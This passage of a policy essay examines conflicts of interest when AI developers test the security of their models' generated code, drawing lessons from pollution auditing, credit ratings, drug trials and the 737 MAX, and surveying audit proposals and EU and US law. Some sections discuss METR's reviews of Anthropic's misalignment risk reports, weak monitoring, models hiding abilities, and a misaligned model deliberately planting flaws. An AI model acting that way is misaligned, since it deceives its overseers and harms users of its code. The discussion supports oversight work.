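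The lessons apply fairly directly to generated code, since both cases concern software security and a clean result proves little in either. Returning to government evaluation would be harder because it often took two or three years, and an AI developer would replace the model several times in that period.

### Websites that paid for a trust seal

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether a paid certificate was a sign that a website could be trusted. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, certified websites' privacy practices, and the sites displayed its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. In *Certifications and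 Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

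Dubious websites have the most to gain from a trust seal, so many of them apply. An issuer that earns a fee for each seal but nothing for a rejection (Edelman, 2006) has little reason to turn them away. TRUSTe, one such issuer, had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed, and that every successful site had to change something first. Both this and Edelman's finding could be true, because a bad site can improve enough to earn a seal and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's rules also covered different things from SiteAdvisor's tests, and a site could follow those rules while sending its members hundreds of emails a week. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so his study had a possible conflict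 of interest too.

A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did identify slightly safer sites. Edelman describes seal issuers in general as paid by the companies they certify, so payment alone can't explain why one seal did worse than the other. The comparison supports stricter entry rules regardless of who pays.

For generated code, this warning is mainly about small companies. An unknown seller of coding tools would gain much more from a security seal than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because buyers already know those two and a seal would add little to their reputations.

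### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and inventing the results.

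The trial covered 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. About half, picked at random, moved to a new system for two years. It made four changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
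- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each change would probably have had only a weak effect on its own. An auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if nobody re-checked them. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have won clients if auditors had not been assigned at random.

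Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' readings with these re-checks. The first two rows are approximate because they come from adding up the paper's statistical estimates. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Auditors reported | Re-checks found |
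|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants, old system | 85% | 56% |
| Within the limit, all pollutants, new system | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, boiler dust, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Just under the limit, boiler dust, new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors' reports overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system cut that overstatement by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' reports still had far too many dust readings just under the limit.

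Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms. For AI, this suggests that hiring a reputable evaluator is not enough if the developer can decline to hire it again.

Plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (The researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties.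 The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases less than 1.5 times over it. Similarly, an honest security score for a model would probably change what the developer does only if buyers or regulators act on it.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, but it contains some hints. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after a re-check at one of their plants. The researchers didn't randomise either of these, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

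Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state still hadn't introduced the on-site re-checks four years later. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*).

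The trial supports the whole package but does not estimate the effect of assignment and fixed fees alone. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, the plants themselves pay the fixed fee, so who pays probably matters less than whether the payer can choose the auditor or change the price.

### When Standard & Poor's changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of each bond in a sample issued from 1971 to 1978, so that changes in the economy would affect both ratings.

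While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for a typical issuer in 1974. Jiang and colleagues report in the published version of their study that the rise occurred only on bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

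The switch clearly raised S&P's ratings, but it's less clear that it made them less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Companies may share more private information with an agency they pay, which could explain why weaker companies' ratings rose most, if the agency had the most to learn about them. S&P's earlier ratings could also have been too pessimistic.

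Later evidence is less favourable to the agencies. A study summarised by the Review of Finance found that they gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever type of debt was earning them the most at the time. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a single agency, which found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This supports separating a company's testers from the people who sell its products, which an AI developer could do without hiring anyone from outside.

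Having users pay instead of issuers also creates a conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond want it to look safe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the paying client's position biased the participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Similarly, a bank that had already moved its programmers to one AI model might prefer not to hear that the model's code was insecure.

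The bond evidence supports not letting anyone who wants a particular result pay the evaluator. It also gives a reason for the evaluator to work closely enough with the developer to learn things that outsiders can't. An evaluator paid by the developer may know more about the model and still judge it too leniently.

### Drug trials that the manufacturer funds

Drug companies are more like AI developers than the plants in Gujarat were, because they fund many of the trials of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) drew on 75 papers to compare industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about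 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would.

The industry studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which drug. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The remaining difference probably came from choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to compare against, what dose of it to use, and which results to publish.

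Head-to-head trials weaken one unbiased explanation for sponsors' favourable results, which is that companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that are more likely to work. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that about 90% of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone when olanzapine's maker paid, but risperidone often won when its own maker paid, so the results can't all reflect which drug was better.

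An AI developer makes similar choices when it picks the benchmark, the harness and the older model to compare with. OpenAI's two different scores for GPT-5.5 on SEC-Bench Pro show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The drug evidence supports registering a test and its comparisons in advance and publishing the raw results, because checking only that the developer ran the test carefully would miss most of the problem.

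### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of delegated evaluation, though as a single case it is weaker evidence than the studies above. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf while Boeing pays them. The plane's flight software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

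A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees in that role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

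These facts are consistent with a harmful conflict of interest, but we have no comparison aircraft that the FAA certified entirely by itself. The FAA had also delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. Regulators without a financial stake can also make bad decisions. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and the FAA still let it fly.

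The case supports giving in-house testers a protected way to report directly to someone outside the company. It also suggests that anyone who relies on these testers needs enough expertise to understand their reports.

### Where the comparisons break down

In most of these cases, a company hired somebody else to judge it. An AI developer that scores its own model's code has no auditor to replace with a more lenient one. Its incentive to be lenient may be at least as strong, but that incentive affects its own staff, and assigning evaluators at random can't help until an outsider does the testing. The drug trials and the 737 MAX are therefore closer to the testing developers report in system cards, while Gujarat is closer to an evaluation by a contractor.

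Gujarat's auditors also had an agreed standard. The limit for boiler dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college with the same equipment could show that an auditor's number was false. No comparable limit exists for generated code, and scanners disagree so much that re-checking with a different scanner could make an honest evaluator look corrupt. Paying for accuracy, as Gujarat did, would first require agreement on the tasks, the tools and how to settle disputed findings. Without that agreement, evaluators would learn to match the re-checker rather than find flaws.

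Models also change faster than factories. The typical re-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, when the same boiler was still running. A developer may replace a model within months or alter its safeguards while keeping the same model name. Even if an evaluator kept every program the model wrote, re-checking those programs later wouldn't show whether the current model still writes similar code.

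Public access makes false scores easier to expose. People living near a textile plant couldn't sample its boiler, but anyone can ask a released model for code and attack the result. Once a model is on sale, the payer should therefore have less influence on published scores than in Gujarat, at least for common flaws. That influence may not disappear, since S&P's ratings rose in 1974 even though anyone could compare them with Moody's. Before release, outsiders can't repeat the test, and the only evaluator with access may be one the developer chose and paid.

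## Whether audits, liability and law can correct the incentive

An audit gives an outsider the right to check a developer's tests, so the developer no longer decides alone how hard to look for flaws and what to publish. Liability makes the developer pay for more of the losses that its model's flaws cause, which gives it a financial reason to look harder. As of December 2026, neither does much about ordinary security flaws in generated code. The new laws on advanced AI mostly address catastrophes, and European product law mainly binds the firm that ships the software.

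Either an audit or liability could work in the stopping example, where the developer tested for 13.9 days and left 25 of 100 flaws. If an auditor ensured at least 30 days of testing, 5 flaws would remain, and nobody would have to work out what each flaw cost. If the developer instead had to pay half of the $18,000 per flaw that falls on other people, finding a flaw would be worth $11,000 to it, and it would choose to test for about 31 days. If it paid only a quarter, it would test for nearly 26 days and leave about 8 flaws. Liability can therefore help a lot without covering every loss, but only if victims can trace a loss back to the model. An audit doesn't require tracing losses, but the auditor has to be able to tell 30 days of serious testing from 30 days of superficial testing.

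### What an auditor would do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. Developers now negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of a published result rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. More transparency can't fully solve this because some details are legitimately confidential.

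Many of the paper's authors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, that could get business or influence from audits. This is the kind of conflict of interest the paper wants auditors to disclose, though it does list the affiliations on its first page.

The audit plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues could cover ordinary security flaws. They name buggy code among the failures that developers need to prevent, and one of their four risk categories covers harm to users or other people from an unreliable system's errors. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

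| Assurance level | Length | What the auditor mostly relies on | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Its own tests through the API, plus the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence, including logs, internal documents and interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas it didn't sample | $1 million or more |
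| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million a year |

In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately. They recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

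For generated code, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor could test several versions of a model with the safety classifiers on and off, which would have avoided much of the confusion over Fable 5's scores. But it couldn't reliably detect that a developer had run five tests and published only the best result. A level 2 auditor would see testing logs and repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations, so it should be able to catch this. It would also check that customers were getting the model it tested.

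### Who may audit, and who pays

Under the plan, a lead auditor may hold no direct shares in the company it audits, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. People who move between auditors and developers would normally have to wait before working on an audit. Payment may not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. They want developers to stop paying their auditors before the industry grows much further, and at level 3 they would require the money to come from another source. They leave open what should replace the present system, and set the end of 2026 as a target for progress.

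An auditor should also not depend on one client for much of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers, and even an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each. The plan acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit.

A related proposal is that no firm should both advise and audit the same developer. A firm that does both may be judging its own advice, or may go easy on the developer to protect a larger consulting contract. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and the US then barred auditors of public companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. Brundage and colleagues want similarly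 strict boundaries for AI. Under such a rule, a security company that had helped OpenAI design its tests of generated code couldn't later certify them.

A ban on evaluators advising the developer wouldn't cover every tie between them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is a large firm that doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, so Accenture gains when Anthropic's customers trust the product. The ban wouldn't apply to this work, because Accenture is advising those customers rather than Anthropic.

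### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has done some of the closest outside reviews so far. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

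In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low in July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They might therefore stop agreeing with Anthropic as the models improve, even if the company changes nothing else.

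METR read the internal version of the report, and some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for audits, since someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The public still can't examine the examples and has to take METR's word for them.

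Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". It relied solely on the internal report, which makes it narrower in one respect than a level 1 audit, in which the auditor runs its own tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions.

The terms improved on paper while METR was finishing its work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but in return METR may disclose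 that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic couldn't suppress this review, which went deeper than the earlier one, but readers got a much less complete account of it. The earlier review was published in full, although Anthropic could have suppressed it. Better access probably makes incomplete accounts more likely, because evaluators see more confidential information that they then have to leave out.

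The reviews do suggest that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

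None of these reviews measured how often Claude writes insecure code by mistake. The October review is relevant to generated code only because a misaligned model could plant a flaw on purpose, and weak monitoring would make the flaw harder to catch.

Anthropic's reasons for secrecy would also be much weaker for ordinary flaws. It says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. A table showing how often a model writes each type of flaw would reveal little about how Anthropic trained it. Details of an unfixed flaw that many customers share could help attackers, so an auditor might reasonably withhold them for a while.

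### AI laws and the size of the harm

Three US states have passed laws on developers of frontier models. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Takes effect | Does an outsider have to check? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
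| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yes, in an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Usually, for tests of the riskiest models |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

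An ordinary security flaw wouldn't meet these conditions even if it did enough damage. Suppose a model wrote an unsafe login page for a payment company, and a criminal used it to steal $2 billion. The criminal carried out the attack, and the model only made a programming mistake. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban wouldn't cover a developer that exaggerated how secure its model's code was. General laws against deceptive advertising might, though it would be hard to prosecute a developer for publishing a true score that it had picked from five.

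New York's law is similar to California's because the governor signed it on condition that the legislature amend it to be so. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a first violation can cost $1 million. Neither difference extends the law to ordinary flaws.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It resembles the other two laws, so its auditors will probably examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, not how often its model writes unsafe SQL queries. A developer might be able to bring generated code into the audit by adding it to its own safety framework, but it would have little reason to do so.

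The EU code leaves a little more room to cover insecure code. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other "systemic" risks, including dangers to public safety that could spread widely. The same flaw written by one model into thousands of hospital systems could arguably qualify, but a flaw in a single web shop couldn't.

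SB 53 and the AI Act call for risk assessments but mostly leave the methods undefined, even for the risks they cover, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts haven't agreed on what that is. A developer can therefore choose a method that suits it and still comply.

### Which products a maker may assess itself

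The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary security flaws in software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Makers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws, test them regularly and provide security updates. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The July 2026 amendments that postponed some EU duties on high-risk AI were to the AI Act, a separate law.

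How much outside checking a product needs depends on what it does.

| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, games | The maker |
| Important, class I | Password managers, web browsers, operating systems | The maker, if it fully follows recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual computers | An outside body |
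| Critical | Smart cards, smart-meter gateways | An outside body or an official certification scheme |

The European Commission expects about 90% of products to be in the ordinary group, so makers will normally assess their own products. Makers of free and open-source software in the important classes can also do so if they publish the technical documentation. When the Act does require an outside body, the maker normally chooses and pays it. Roughly the same arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat, although the Act requires governments to approve and supervise the outside bodies.

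The Act puts these duties on the maker of the finished product. If a company uses Claude to write a password manager, the company, not Anthropic, is responsible for the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI do have duties as the makers of Claude Code and Codex, which programmers install on their own computers. Read most naturally, these duties cover whether an attacker could take over the tool, not whether the tool writes secure programs. Nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

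A firm facing a fine has more reason to ask a developer hard questions about the code its model writes. This could increase the buyer pressure that the commercial case for self-testing depends on. The new reports of exploited flaws could also have helped buyers, but the Act doesn't require makers to disclose whether a model wrote the faulty code.

### When an injured person can sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly counts software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law by then. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they judge whether a product was defective.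 The maker of a defective product is still liable if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

This kind of liability suits the stopping problem because the directive doesn't accept a company's own ignorance as a defence. If developers were liable only for flaws they knew about, they could protect themselves by not looking. A maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence wouldn't cover a common SQL injection flaw.

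However, the directive covers only some losses. People can claim for injury, for damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and for the destruction or corruption of personal data files. Businesses can't claim, and losing money or privacy isn't enough without one of these other harms. A family might have a claim if an attacker used a flaw in a photo app to wipe its pictures, but probably not if the attacker copied the family's names and addresses instead. In that case, data protection law might let the family claim against the firm that held the data. SQL injection typically results in stolen information, so the directive doesn't cover much of the harm that generated code is likely to do.

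How the software uses the model partly determines whether the model's developer could be liable. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the photo app sends requests to GPT-6 while it runs, OpenAI's service looks like a component. The developer's liability is less clear when a model wrote the app's code but plays no part in running it. The directive's preamble treats source code as information, and so excludes "the mere source code of software" from the products the directive covers. A developer could argue that its model supplied only information, which the firm turned into a product.

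The injured person could reply that the coding agent is itself a product, and that it was defective because it wrote dangerous code. That argument has some merit, but the developer would answer that a competent firm should have reviewed the code first. Until a court decides, the firm that shipped the software is the obvious defendant.

The firm could then try to recover the money from the developer, but developers' usual disclaimers and caps on liability would make that difficult. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

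### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics doubt that auditors who work closely with a developer can stay independent of it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

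METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against the strongest version of this, but a friendly auditor might criticise the reasoning and still be too ready to agree that the risk is low. Gyges is clearly right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. A law could make the audits compulsory, but it would also need to stop developers from replacing strict auditors with lenient ones, and someone would have to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Re-checks of this kind were part of the reforms that worked in Gujarat.

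Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the states' $500 million threshold. It could be a serious burden for a small developer, which is a reason to exempt small developers or require less of them. Auditing only generated code would also cost much less than auditing a whole company, because the model fees for a test like Endor's are small and most of the cost would be staff time.

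There may not be enough qualified auditors. Many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them, so strict independence rules shrink the pool further. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The shortage looks like a real obstacle to detecting hidden misalignment, but finding ordinary security flaws takes more familiar skills. For decades, companies have hired outsiders to attack their software, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in such specialists.

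Developers might also have to delay releases, which can leave customers with an older, less secure model. The length of the delay depends on what the auditor must finish beforehand. Even if all 200 of Endor's tasks took the full 40 minutes allowed, running them 20 at a time would take less than seven hours. Reviewing the company's records takes months, but the auditor could do that once a year instead of before each release. The audit result would have to expire when the developer changed the model or its safeguards, or customers would be relying on an audit of something they no longer use.

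Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside auditors could be valuable but worries that people talk about verification as if the science were further along than it is. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. More money and staff wouldn't fix this. If auditors rely on private judgement in place of such methods, outsiders never see the evidence, so the field can't develop standards.

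The objection is much weaker for generated code, because an auditor can check a claim such as "This model left the old flaw in 95 of 161 working solutions." People would still disagree about which tasks, scanners and harness to use. A law that specified a single benchmark would also encourage developers to train for it, so each audit would need fresh tasks.

### The gap that remains

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lyon has a chatbot build an online store, and an attacker uses SQL injection to copy 4,000 customers' names and addresses. The harm is far too small for the state laws or the EU code. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover an ordinary website that the shopkeeper runs but doesn't sell as a product. The Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate the customers for their loss of privacy. Data protection law applies, but it makes the shopkeeper responsible for keeping the customers' data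 secure. The chatbot developer's terms will probably limit any payment to the shopkeeper to a small sum.

None of these rules clearly requires the developer to measure how often its model makes this mistake, or to share any measurements with the shopkeeper. The law holds the person least able to find the flaw responsible for it, and places almost no duty on the developer, which could make the flaw less common for everyone.

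Making developers liable for every such loss would go too far, because they would also pay for their customers' carelessness. A narrower law could require them to have an outsider measure the flaws in the code each major release generates and publish the rates by weakness class. Illinois could add this to the audits its law already requires from 2028. The companies that build shop software and choose a model for it might read the results, though the shopkeeper probably wouldn't.
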